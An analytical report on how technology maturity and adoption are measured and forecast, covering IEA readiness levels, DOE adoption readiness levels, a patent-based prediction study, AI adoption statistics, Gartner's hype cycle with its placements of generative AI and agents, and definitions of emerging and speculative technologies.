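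### How long the wait has been

The IEA's accounts of solar cells, wind turbines and lithium-ion batteries show how long the whole process can take. Most of the dates below come from the IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*.

| Technology | Starting point | Later milestone | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | First cell, 1880s | 1% of world electricity, 2015 | 130 years |
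| Solar power | First panel, 1954 | 1% of world electricity, 2015 | 61 years |
| Wind power | First turbine, 1880s | 1% of Denmark's electricity, a century later | 100 years |
| Wind power | First turbine, 1880s | 1% of world electricity, 2008 | 125 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | First prototypes, around 1980 | Mass market, by 2010 | 30 years |

The two rows for solar power differ by about 70 years only because they start from different prototypes, and the IEA has used both. The choice of end point also changes the length, since solar power reached 1% of Germany's electricity in 2008, seven years before it reached 1% of the world's.

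Splitting the lag into two stages, from prototype to market and from market to a 1% share, is more informative. According to the IEA, solar panels took about 30 years to get from the 1954 prototype to the market and another 25 to supply 1% of a country's electricity, first reached in Spain. Cars with lithium-ion batteries also took about 30 years to reach the market, but then only six to reach 1% of car sales in Norway. Norway had a head start because companies and governments had spent nearly two decades trying to sell electric cars with other kinds of battery. Later adopters generally move faster. The Philippines took about 10 years to get 1% of its electricity from solar power, half as long as Germany.

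Across energy technologies, the time from first prototype to 1% of a national market has ranged from 20 to almost 70 years. For technologies that were still unfinished in 2020, such as long-haul electric trucks, the IEA projected that this would take from 18 years to more than 100, according to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020).

All the historical figures describe technologies that succeeded, so they have the same survivorship bias as the NASA records of development times. The comparison between solar panels and batteries is also of limited help to forecasters. The IEA thinks small, mass-produced products spread faster than large plants because companies can test and replace each generation quickly. That is plausible and fits batteries, but solar panels are also small and mass-produced, and they took 25 years to go from first sale to 1%.

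### The IEA's levels beyond 9

By 2020 the IEA had decided that the readiness scale ended too early at level 9, and had added two levels. A technology at level 10 was commercial and competitive but still needed work to fit into the wider energy system. The IEA's *Innovation Gaps* describes level 11 as "predictable growth".

Adding levels 10 and 11 did little to separate technologies within level 9. The EESI's *a look at the status of five energy storage technologies*, which uses the 11-level scale, lists lithium-ion batteries, flywheels and redox flow batteries (which store energy in tanks of liquid) at level 9. Lithium-ion batteries were already in phones and cars around the world, while flywheels and redox flow batteries had small, specialized markets. Pumped hydro, which stores energy by moving water uphill, is at level 11.

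In 2025 the IEA introduced a different division, and its current table has no level 10 or 11. Instead it splits level 9 into three stages:

- **9A, awaiting adoption:** the technology has few customers and installations, in few places.
- **9B, building momentum:** several installations are running, and buyers in new regions have started to copy them.
- **9C, commercial in many markets:** the technology has long experience in varied settings, established suppliers and broad adoption.

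The letters are an improvement because they let a reader tell a product that nobody buys from one that is widely used. Levels 1 to 9 record what someone has demonstrated, and the letters record how widely people use it, so one scale now measures two things. Both describe only the present. A product that went on sale last month and one that has failed to find buyers for fifteen years can both be at 9A, although their prospects are probably very different. The IEA sets no market share at which a technology moves from one stage to the next, so assessors have to judge what counts as "broad" adoption.

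### Technologies that stay on the shelf

The IEA tracks 640 energy technologies, and about 115 of them are on sale but not yet in use at any real scale. Almost 80 of these reached readiness level 9 more than five years ago. About half of the stalled technologies involve hydrogen, carbon capture or the efficiency and electrification of buildings.

Technologies seem to move more easily before level 9 than after it. Of the almost 400 designs and components that the IEA describes as pre-commercial, around 40% have moved up at least one broad stage in the five years since 2020, for example from large prototype to demonstration. Of those already at level 9 in 2020, only 20% have progressed further. The scale is ordinal, so its steps may differ in size, and these figures don't show that finding a market is twice as hard as building a prototype.

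The 50 upgrades in readiness that the IEA recorded in 2025 only matched the yearly average it reports. More importantly, upgrades measure progress in development, so a government could pay for dozens of them without changing the equipment its citizens use.

The successes are also concentrated. Lithium-ion batteries made several other technologies practical, including electric vehicles, charging equipment and "virtual power plants", which coordinate many small sources of power. This group accounts for almost half of the technologies on the list that have entered large-scale use in the past five years. One cheap component did more to bring technologies into widespread use than most of the separate development programs, and an assessor who rated each technology on its own could easily have missed the connection.

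The stalled share may not hold for technology in general. The IEA chose many of its entries because they could cut emissions, which customers often don't pay for, and it divides some technologies more finely than others. It also accepts that some of the 115 should fail, because a rival is better or the problem they were meant to solve has gone away. The list doesn't show how many of the 80 older cases should fail for these reasons.

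### Adoption readiness levels

The US Department of Energy built a separate scale for the obstacles that readiness levels omit. *Commercial Adoption Readiness Assessment Tool (CARAT)*, by Tian, Mees and colleagues (2023), lists 17 kinds of risk in four groups: whether the product offers value at its price, whether the market will accept it, whether the necessary money, materials and workers exist, and whether regulators and communities will allow it. An assessor rates each risk low, medium or high.

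Cost risk, for example, is rated low if the technology is already cheaper than its rivals or is clearly on course to match them within three years. It is medium if matching them will take longer but the path is clear, and high if there is no clear path without substantial further research. Each rating includes a forecast, but the assessor doesn't have to give a probability.

The assessor can then count the medium and high ratings and look up an adoption readiness level (ARL) from 1 to 9, though some of the resulting levels are odd.

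| High risks | Medium risks | Adoption readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 0 | 8 or more | 1 |

A product that is cheap, popular and easy to make but illegal under current rules has one high risk, so it scores 8, in the band for high readiness. A product with eight moderate problems, such as workers who need extra training or factories that need minor changes, scores 1, yet it might well reach customers first. This is the weakest-link problem again, because a count of risks can't show that a single risk is enough to keep a product off the market.

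Tian and colleagues tell users they may change the table, warn against "false precision", and say the main value lies in seeing which risks are the barriers. The Department of Energy's *Who Should Use ARL?* adds that the tool is deliberately simple and not a rigorous quantitative analysis. Yet Tian and colleagues also suggest using the score to compare technologies in a portfolio, which makes sense only if a higher score tends to mean easier adoption.

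Nobody seems to have published a test of that. The Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels (ARL) Framework* lists success stories, including a pilot at Sandia National Laboratories that helped research teams understand their markets and apply for funding. These are reasonable benefits, but none of the stories compares a score with later sales. A proper test would mean scoring many technologies and later checking whether the scores predicted uptake better than readiness levels alone. Tian and colleagues recommend looking three to five years ahead, so the earliest assessments, from 2023, are only now old enough to check.

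The Niskanen Center's *Adoption Readiness Levels for Energy Technologies* (2026) presents an assessment of next-generation geothermal power and proposes tracking scores over time to judge when a technology no longer needs public support. Decisions about support would then depend heavily on an untested score. The individual ratings are safer to use. If an assessment rates permits as the only high risk for a geothermal project, a legislator can work on permits without relying on the total score.

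Adoption readiness can also be higher than technical readiness. The Idaho National Laboratory points out that an unfinished technology may have an easy route into an established market, while a mature one may face rules or costs that deter buyers.

Many other scales of this kind now exist. *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) describes separate five-level scales for regulation and markets, and a "balanced" version that also covers public acceptance and organizations. The Electric Power Research Institute's review, *Program on Technology Innovation*, recommends using several such frameworks alongside readiness levels. Using more scales makes it harder to overlook an obstacle but doesn't make any of the scores a better predictor.

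### Can early data predict the curve?

Another approach is to skip expert ratings and look for patterns in the records of past technologies. Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, did this with US patents from 2002 to 2022. Patent offices give each invention codes for its technical fields. Yousef and colleagues treated the first appearance of two codes together as a new technology, which gave them 201,710 cases. For each case, they counted how many later patents combined the same two codes.

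A program sorted the resulting curves into three shapes. About 69% of the technologies grew for most of the 20 years, 28% leveled off midway and 3% stopped growing almost at once. Yousef and colleagues then trained models to predict the shape of a technology's curve from seven facts available in its first year, such as the number of early patents and the variety of fields they covered.

The best model had a ROC-AUC of 0.914. ROC-AUC is roughly the chance that a model ranks a technology that belongs in a group above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The score is weaker evidence than it seems that early signs reveal a technology's future, because a model given only the year the technology appeared scored 0.874. That model also picked the right shape 86.9% of the time, against 86.8% for the model given all seven facts.

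This is partly because the data stop in 2022. A technology from 2017 has only five years of records, so its curve goes flat after that whatever happens next, and the year alone is enough to predict this. To remove the effect, Yousef and colleagues repeated the test using only technologies with ten full years of data. Predictions from the seven facts then scored 0.661, and predictions from the year alone scored 0.621. The curve shapes were also less distinct over ten years, so the missing data don't explain the whole drop in scores. Still, the first-year facts add fairly little to knowing the date.

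The study covers only technologies that at least 20 later patents reused, so it can't help with an investor's first question, whether anyone will take up the technology at all. Patent reuse also measures inventors' interest, so the stalled hydrogen equipment on the IEA's list could show healthy growth in reuse without having any customers.

### AI: ability, availability and use

AI is hard to describe with a single maturity label because its parts have moved at very different speeds. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate advances in methods, such as large language models, from the applications that companies build with them and from adoption by people and organizations. They expect adoption to be slow because organizations have to change how they work. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit from electric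 motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and routines.

AI models have improved quickly. In early 2023 the best public models often made mistakes in school algebra, and in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI became widely available even faster, because OpenAI could offer ChatGPT to most internet users almost as soon as it released the chatbot in November 2022.

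Use by firms has grown more slowly than either, though quickly by the standards of solar power. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. About a third of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools in 2025. The share of firms using AI more than doubled in two years, but these figures count users without measuring how much they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a US survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of adults used generative AI, but mostly so rarely that their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A forecaster has to decide whether the number of users or the amount of use matters for the decision at hand.

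Eurostat's three figures also show how hard it is to estimate the ceiling on adoption from early data. If all firms eventually use AI, a logistic curve through the 2023 and 2025 figures gives 12.9% for 2024 and 78% for 2030. If only 40% ever do, the curve through the same two points gives 13.3% and 39%. The actual 2024 figure was 13.5%, which is close to both estimates, so the data up to 2025 give little basis for choosing between the two forecasts for 2030.

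A count of firms also misses improvements in the software they already use. A company that signed up for a chatbot in 2023 may have received several much better models since then without making any new decision, and Eurostat would still count it as one user. The starting date for AI is as debatable as it was for solar cells. AI took about 70 years to reach a fifth of European firms if the count starts with the first neural networks of the 1950s, but about three years if it starts with ChatGPT.

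For AI, as for other technologies, a readiness level belongs to a part in a particular use. A language model that drafts emails for millions of people is proven at that task, but not at deciding who receives a welfare payment. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) proposes rating not only the model but also whether a particular public body has the legal basis, infrastructure and staff to run a particular system at a particular scale. A welfare office can't use the system without an agreement to share the necessary data, however well the model performs in tests.

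## The hype cycle: a scale of expectations

Gartner's hype cycle covers the years when a technology may have plenty of publicity but few of the buyers needed to plot an adoption curve or the test results needed to assign a readiness level. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first chart in 1995. The company now produces more than 100 a year for different fields and industries, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*.

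### The five stages

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe what usually happens at each stage.

| Stage | Publicity | Products and users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts interest | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing to buy |
| Peak of inflated expectations | The media discuss how the technology will change business and society | Expensive early products that need customizing; most companies only watch |
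| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public and the press loses interest | Some sellers merge or close, while others improve their products |
| Slope of enlightenment | Users learn where the technology helps | Adoption often starts well below 5% |
| Plateau of productivity | Coverage settles down | About 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology or is doing so |

Gartner has since renamed the first stage the "innovation trigger" but kept the sequence. Most of the curve covers a period when hardly anyone uses the technology, and the curve ends at about the point where adoption speeds up.

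### An expectations curve plus a maturity curve

Linden and Fenn blame the first rise on "vacuous hype", mainly from the media, and credit the second to better performance and growing adoption. The hype cycle is therefore two curves added together: a bell-shaped curve of excitement that rises and collapses, and an S-shaped curve of maturity that starts later. They give no formula, but a simple one reproduces the shape:

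height in year t = A × e^(−(t − a)² / 2) + M / (1 + e^(−(t − b)))

A is the height of the excitement at its peak, and a is the year it peaks. M is the level that maturity eventually reaches, and b is the year it reaches half that level. The table uses the invented values A = 80, a = 2, M = 60 and b = 7.

| Year | Excitement | Maturity | Hype cycle (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
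| 4 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 57 | 57 |

A technology that never matures has M = 0, so it follows the excitement column alone. In year 2, a technology that will succeed stands at 80.4 and one that will fail stands at 80.0, a difference no analyst could detect. Even in year 4, the values are only 14 and 11. A technology's height near the peak is almost no help in predicting whether it will recover, because M, which produces the recovery, has barely begun to rise.

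Adding the excitement and maturity curves also requires a common unit, which they don't have. Gartner labeled the vertical axis "visibility" in 2003, but it now says, in the notes to its *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), that the axis measures expectations. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions, since a scandal makes a technology more visible and lowers what people expect of it. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) lists this unclear measure among the model's main weaknesses.

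Heights on the hype cycle curve aren't comparable between technologies either. Linden and Fenn explain that each technology has its own scale, so mesh networks (wireless devices that relay signals to each other) could be at their peak and still get less attention than a more popular technology far from its peak.

### How a technology gets its place

Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by consensus. Early in the cycle they rely mainly on the level of hype, and later, when there is more evidence, mainly on maturity, performance and adoption. Early and late positions therefore measure different things. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, media citations and client inquiries among the inputs.

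Analysts use judgment to decide a technology's final position on the chart. A different analyst may be responsible for each dot, and dozens or sometimes hundreds of colleagues may argue about where the dots go. Analysts have admitted in interviews that less experienced colleagues tend to move their dots forward every year, even without evidence of more adoption.

Because the shape of the curve is fixed, analysts decide only where on it to place each technology. They can't show that a technology spread without a peak, or that it fell and never recovered, so they can only leave such a technology off the chart. Even a large collection of hype cycle charts is therefore no evidence that technologies follow the curve, since Gartner would have drawn the same curve whatever had happened.

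One technology can also hold several positions on the curve at once, because a position, like a readiness level, applies to a particular use. In 2003 Linden and Fenn put speech recognition for call centers on the slope and speech recognition for desktop computers in the trough.

Analysts also mark each dot with the estimated years until the technology reaches the plateau (less than 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 10, or more than 10), or with a symbol if they expect it to become obsolete first. Perri (2022), in *What is New in the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies*, reports that only a few of that year's 25 technologies were likely to reach mainstream adoption in as little as two years, and that many would take ten or more.

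These estimates are the closest thing to a forecast on the chart, and they would be more useful with probabilities attached. Their end point can also move, because Linden and Fenn accept that a technology's target audience may shrink to a niche. If 300 of 10,000 possible companies use a product, adoption is 3%. If analysts later decide that only 1,000 companies ever had a use for it, adoption becomes 30% and the product has reached the plateau with no new customers.

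Gartner's figures for the length of the whole cycle vary widely. Linden and Fenn give two to four years for "fast-track" technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for "long-fuse" ones, which may need new infrastructure, regulation or basic science. Gartner's current material says that innovations often take three to five years. Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst who wrote a book on the model with Fenn, told The Irish Times that cycles can last 10 to 30 years. A technology's position on the curve therefore gives little idea of how long the rest of the cycle will take without the analyst's separate estimate.

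### Overshoot is easier to show than recovery

According to the hype cycle, expectations for a technology usually rise too high, and the technology then recovers and spreads. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

The evidence for overshoot is fairly good. Shi and Herniman describe Alkemade and Suurs's study of biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which drew on several thousand public statements of hope or doubt about the fuels. It found signs of a hype pattern in all three technologies it followed.

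Some overshoot is bound to appear on the charts, however, because analysts pick technologies when they are getting unusual attention, which will probably decline later. A fall after the peak shows that the earlier expectations were unusually high, but not that they were unreasonable.

Recovery is much less certain. Linden and Fenn write that most technologies will "inevitably" go through enthusiasm and disillusionment, but they also list many exceptions:

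- Fast-track technologies, such as instant messaging, can skip the peak and the trough.
- "Phoenix" technologies, such as artificial intelligence and biometrics, keep cycling between excitement and disappointment.
- "Ghost" technologies, such as interactive television in 2003, basically work but lack interested users.
- Others become obsolete, or disappear into other products.

The list is probably accurate, but it covers nearly everything that can happen to a technology, so hardly any single case could count against the model. A fair test has to measure how often technologies complete the full path.

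### What the tests found

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after finding no useful retrospective of Gartner's charts. He found more than 200 different entries on the yearly charts of emerging technologies, of which more than 50 appeared in only one year. Few moved through an identifiable cycle, and most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 were not on the charts when they were first spreading.

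The technologies on the 1995 chart had different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, became so common that people no longer remark on it. Emergent computing vanished from public view. Speech recognition seemed nearly mature in 1995 but took decades longer, and in 2003 Linden and Fenn placed its desktop version in the trough.

Icon Ventures, summarizing Mullany's review, wrote that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." Mullany himself concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", a line the writer David Gerard quotes in a critique of the model. Mullany thinks people believe in the cycle because it makes a good story and because they remember the past as neater than it was. But his review is one investor's reading of the charts, and someone else might classify the entries differently.

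The Economist reached a similar result in 2024, estimating that only about a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of them fall into the trough, because 40% of a half is a fifth. The rest either spread without a crash or never get far enough to have one. Readers who assume that a technology in the trough will recover as the curve shows are overconfident, since the odds are only about 40%.

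In *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truong (2025) cites a more favorable result from a study by Kaivo-Oja, in which most of 151 emerging technologies moved through all five stages. "Most" is hard to reconcile with one-fifth, and Truong doesn't explain how the study identified the stages. If they came from Gartner's placements, the result would partly reflect Gartner's habit of moving technologies along a fixed curve.

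Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found "incongruences" with the company's reports. They suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary life cycle models. A burst of patents or research spending followed by a slump would then count as hype, whether or not the technology had appeared on a hype cycle chart.

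### Missing entries and changed names

Technologies keep dropping out of the record, which is a practical problem for all of these tests. Gartner profiles about 2,000 technologies and frameworks a year but puts only a few on its emerging technologies chart. A chart with 25 places, as in 2022, has room for little more than 1% of them. An entry may disappear because the technology failed, because it became ordinary, or because an editor wanted the space, so Mullany's 50 single-year entries are not necessarily failures.

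Names change too. Linden and Fenn describe how machine learning and statistical regression merged into "data mining" in the 1990s, and how grid computing split into commercial and scientific versions. A researcher who searches for the old name would record a disappearance each time. Technologies can also enter the hype cycle late. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on it in 2006, already on the slope, without having been at the peak.

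How a study counts the technologies it loses track of can decide its result. Suppose a researcher follows 100 technologies from the peak, sees 20 reach the plateau and 30 fail, and loses track of 50. The share that recovered could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Leaving out the lost cases gives 40%, but this assumes that they did about as well as the others. They probably did worse, since people tend to keep writing about successes, but some may have succeeded and become so common, as a standard part of every phone for example, that people stopped using their original names.

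A researcher could settle some of this by taking every technology on one year's charts, following each through any changes of name, and comparing its adoption with the estimated years to the plateau. Gartner is in the best position to do this because it has more than two decades of charts.

### What Gartner can say in reply

Gartner no longer describes the pattern as inevitable for everything, and writes in its current material that "some fall off along the way". It also describes its publications as opinions rather than statements of fact, although it calls the hype cycle an "objective map" on the same page.

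The hype cycle is easier to defend as a warning to buyers. Fenn has said that the message was originally "adopter beware", because sellers exaggerate and companies rush to follow one another. Linden and Fenn advise companies not to buy a technology just because it is at the peak or dismiss it just because it is in the trough. They recommend other tools, such as scorecards, for ranking technologies. In 1999 a Gartner analyst applied the curve to online business and predicted the dot-com crash. Fenn regards this as validation, but one successful prediction can't show how many others failed.

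Most of the criticism of the hype cycle doesn't undermine the advice to be wary at the peak, because that advice assumes only that expectations overshoot. But the advice to start buying in the trough depends on the weaker claim that a recovery will follow. Linden and Fenn are more cautious, suggesting only that planners start looking at the technology once solid products exist.

It is unclear whether the chart restrains early buying. A cautious manager could cite it in a meeting to argue for waiting, but it could also encourage people to buy sooner. Vendors and investors follow the charts closely, and they can see from a technology's place at the peak that it is widely discussed. Some readers will take that as a reason to hurry.

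### Expectations as causes of progress

Some researchers treat expectations as one cause of a technology's success or failure. Shi and Herniman review this work, including research by Konrad and colleagues on the hype around fuel cells, which turn hydrogen into electricity.

Fuel cells need several groups to act together. Carmakers won't build hydrogen cars unless someone else builds filling stations, and vice versa. If both groups expect fuel cells to succeed, each has a reason to begin, and their investments make success more likely. Konrad and colleagues found that shared expectations motivated companies and gave them a common point of reference. The process can reverse when trial results disappoint, a rival technology looks better or financial markets worsen. Fuel cells then lose money and partners, and progress slows, so pessimism about them is partly self-fulfilling.

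On this account, the trough can cause failure. A widely read chart might contribute a little, since placing a technology in the trough may discourage the investment it needs to recover. Gartner's analysts generally accept that their placements influence markets. This makes a placement's accuracy harder to judge, because a later failure could reflect either good foresight or the effect of the label.

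Research on expectations is useful to forecasters because investment and public promises leave records years before the first sales, when adoption curves can predict very little. But a single curve hides differences in expectations between groups. According to Shi and Herniman, early adopters pay more attention to technical publications and late adopters to the mainstream media, so the two groups' expectations may peak at different times.

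Expectations also can't overcome every obstacle. Fusion companies have raised billions of dollars because investors believe in them. The money pays for magnets and test machines, but it can't change how much energy a plasma needs.

### Generative AI and agents on the chart

AI has long been on Gartner's charts and has often disappointed. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed artificial intelligence and "intelligent agents" among the phoenix technologies. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had appeared on a chart by 2020 (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*).

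Generative AI reached the top of Gartner's AI chart in 2023 and had started down by 2024, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Yet in August 2024 Gartner (2024) published a chart for finance departments with generative AI at the peak. Both placements may have been right, because finance managers could have been a few months behind everyone else.

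In 2025 Gartner moved generative AI into the trough. Spotlight AR's *Key findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) attributes the move to trouble proving business value and difficulties with governance. The same chart put AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, at the peak (Gartner, 2025). The chart came out only weeks after AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model can get much better at mathematics while managers become less confident that it will pay for itself, and a reader who took "trough" to mean that the technology had stalled would have been badly wrong.

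Cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, moved backwards on the hype cycle, from the slope in 2023 to the bottom of the trough in 2024. Gartner explained that many new services based on generative AI had come to market, and that users had met problems with capacity, reliability, frequent model updates and changing costs. The older services had not necessarily become worse, but the name now also covered newer and less stable products. Broad names cause the same difficulty for readiness levels. A manager who expected steady progress because of the 2023 position would have been wrong about the following year.

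Gartner's adoption thresholds also fit poorly with its AI placements. About a third of the EU public used generative AI in 2025, which would match the start of the plateau if the target audience were the general public. Gartner's audience is businesses, and it was looking at whether the tools paid off, so placing generative AI in the trough is defensible, but only as a statement about disappointment and not about how many people use the technology.

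Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts agents at the peak, but Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives found that 17% of organizations had deployed them. Linden and Fenn wrote that almost nobody uses a technology at its peak and that the slope of enlightenment often starts with adoption well below 5%. By those numbers, agents would already be past the trough. Gartner would presumably reply that most deployments are narrow and that fully autonomous agents aren't ready for most business uses.

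More than 60% of the surveyed organizations expected to deploy agents within two years, which would be a rise of over 40 percentage points. The share of EU firms using any kind of AI rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2025. The two groups of firms differ, and companies that already use AI may find agents easier to add, but the surveyed organizations' plans still look optimistic.

In October 2026, Gartner (2026) repeated both figures and predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. This is closer to a forecast than a position on the hype cycle is, because it has a number and a date. Checking it would require a count of projects and a rule for what counts as a cancellation.

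A high cancellation rate is also compatible with rapid adoption. If companies each started three agent projects, and each project had an independent 40% chance of cancellation, about 94% of the companies would still have at least one project left. Companies often try several things and keep what works, so cancellations alone wouldn't show that agents had failed.

The growth in AI spending is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a trough, in which interest fades and sellers close. Kitson (2026), in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, reports Gartner's estimate that AI spending will reach $2.7 trillion this year, which implies about $1.8 trillion in 2025. That spending is revenue for companies that sell chips, servers, cloud services and software, among others. The total covers all AI, not just generative AI.

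Much of the revenue depends on expectations, though, because it comes from companies building data centers for customers they hope to have. In another October 2026 estimate, Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centers would need cumulative revenue of $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It warned that more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending could be exposed to write-downs. A chipmaker's sales therefore reflect its customers' optimism, and only the revenue those customers earn from people using AI can show whether they were right.

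## Existing, emerging and speculative technologies

Gartner describes the stages of its hype cycle, but authors who sort technologies into tiers often leave the tiers undefined. The definitions that do exist are based on different criteria, including test results, sales, expected impact and years to arrival.

### What counts as existing

"Existing" can mean that someone has shown the technology working, that a company sells it, or that many people use it. The energy technologies that the IEA considers stalled are on sale but not widely used, so they exist in the second sense but not the third.

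Some studies define only "emerging" technologies, leaving readers to infer what counts as existing. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), a study of military technology, defines emerging technologies as those that are immature or not widely used, but are expected to have a major effect on international peace and security. By implication, an existing technology must be both mature and widely used. That is a high bar for weapons. Navies have operated nuclear-powered submarines since the 1950s, for example, but few countries own one.

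### Five attributes of an emerging technology

Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) offer a more detailed definition in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* They found 2,201 publications from 1971 to mid-2014 with "emerging technology" or a close variant in the title, and traced 12 studies that defined the term, from which they drew five attributes.

| Attribute | Meaning | Definitions that include it (of 12) |
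|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | It works on a different principle from its rivals, or does something new in its field | 2 |
| Relatively fast growth | Papers, patents, funding or firms increase faster than for other technologies in the field | 3 |
| Coherence | A lasting community of specialists treats it as a subject of its own | 4 |
| Prominent impact | It could change a whole economy, or one area such as the diagnosis of a single disease | 9 |
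| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, or people disagree about what the technology is for | 7 |

Researchers can count patents today, but the two most common attributes in definitions of emerging technologies concern the future. Calling a technology emerging therefore usually means making a forecast without a date or a probability. One of the 12 studies claimed nearly universal agreement that novelty and growth define emerging technologies, yet few of the others mention either.

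Rotolo and colleagues also describe three periods. In pre-emergence, the technology is a concept with little growth and may never emerge. In emergence, specialists settle on a few designs, and the numbers of papers, firms and prototypes rise quickly. In post-emergence, growth levels off or declines, and people understand the possible outcomes, perhaps well enough to assign probabilities to them.

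They drew these changes as S-shaped curves, but only as an illustration. They think an absolute threshold for any attribute is rather meaningless, because novelty and growth depend on what else is happening in the same field. That is reasonable, but without a cutoff, two analysts can apply the definition correctly and still put the same technology in different periods.

Other authors use a time limit, which is easier to apply. In two of the 12 definitions, the limit is 15 years or 10 to 15 years. *Ethical and social impacts-driven horizon scanning of new and emerging technologies* (Porcari, Buceti and colleagues, 2022), written for the EU-funded TechEthos project, counts a technology as new and emerging if it is expected to be developed and deployed within 5 to 10 years. A technology expected in 12 years would be emerging under the longer limits but not under this one.

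### Four meanings of "speculative"

Few authors define "speculative". The pre-emergence period is probably the closest thing to a definition, but it combines the idea that the technology is still only a concept with the idea that it may never arrive. In ordinary use the word has at least four meanings, and a technology can fit one without fitting the others.

| Meaning | A technology that fits | A meaning it doesn't fit |
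|---|---|---|
| Improbable: it will probably never work | A perpetual motion machine | Thinly evidenced, because the physics that rules it out is extremely well tested |
| Distant: it is decades away | Fusion plants that sell power at scale, on a typical public roadmap | Untested, because tokamaks produced fusion in 1968 |
| Untested: nobody has tried it | BP's new valves for a blowout preventer, before any test under pressure | Distant, because a quick test in a pressure chamber could have raised their rating |
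| Thinly evidenced: there is little reliable information | A device for controlling an invasive species, known only from an online video | Distant, because the device may already work |

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) give the video example in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* and point out that an unverified post can be the first sign of something important.

The different meanings of "speculative" call for different responses. Someone can test an untested technology or make a few phone calls to fill in thin evidence, but neither will bring a distant technology closer. Calling a technology improbable also requires a date. A fusion plant that sells electricity by 2028 is much less likely than one that does so by 2060, and an author who calls fusion speculative without giving a date could mean either. Whether a speculative risk deserves action depends on the size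 of the harm as well as its probability.

### Sorting by years

Tiers seem most objective when they are based on years to arrival. Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) interviewed staff at 11 US agencies for *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* and grouped the agencies by how far ahead they looked.

| Years ahead | Typical decision | Example |
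|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | How to respond to a technology that is ready or nearly ready | The Commerce Department decides whether to control its export |
| 5–20 | Which research to fund | The Air Force's research office chooses projects |
| 20–30 | How to plan long-term investments | The Energy Information Administration models energy supply and demand |

Sylak-Glassman and colleagues devised these groups themselves, and they state that a group shows how far ahead an agency is concerned, not how developed a technology is. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency is in both the 0–5 year and 5–20 year groups because it responds to current threats and also funds research. The same technology can be in all three groups. For example, export officials might study a battery that is already on sale while the Air Force funds a better one and energy modelers estimate how batteries will affect the grid in 25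 years.

For many of the staff, keeping up with new technologies that already existed was the bigger problem, and they weren't asking for forecasts. Several agencies responsible for monitoring emerging technologies were mostly monitoring products already available. In those offices, "emerging" meant something closer to "new to us".

### Sorting by vote or by importance

Horizon scans are organized searches for early signs of threats and opportunities. In the annual conservation scan that Wintle and colleagues describe, about 25 experts each submit two to five issues that seem novel, plausible and potentially important. They score all the issues anonymously, and the organizers keep about twice as many as they need for the final list. Each expert then investigates about five issues, usually outside their own specialty, in the hope that they will have fewer preconceptions. At a workshop, the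 group discusses the findings, asks whether each issue is new or an old one renamed, and scores everything again. The 15 highest-scoring issues are published.

An issue ranked sixteenth may be just as likely to happen as one ranked fifteenth, since the cutoff reflects the length of the list. The score also combines plausibility and impact, so a high score could mean a likely event with modest effects or an unlikely one with enormous effects.

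The TechEthos project started with several hundred technologies from published reports, selected about 150, grouped them into 35 families, reduced these to 16 and then chose three: climate engineering, digital extended reality and neurotechnologies. Almost 100 experts contributed. The team chose the three mainly for their ethical and social effects, so a technology's removal is not evidence that it is less mature.

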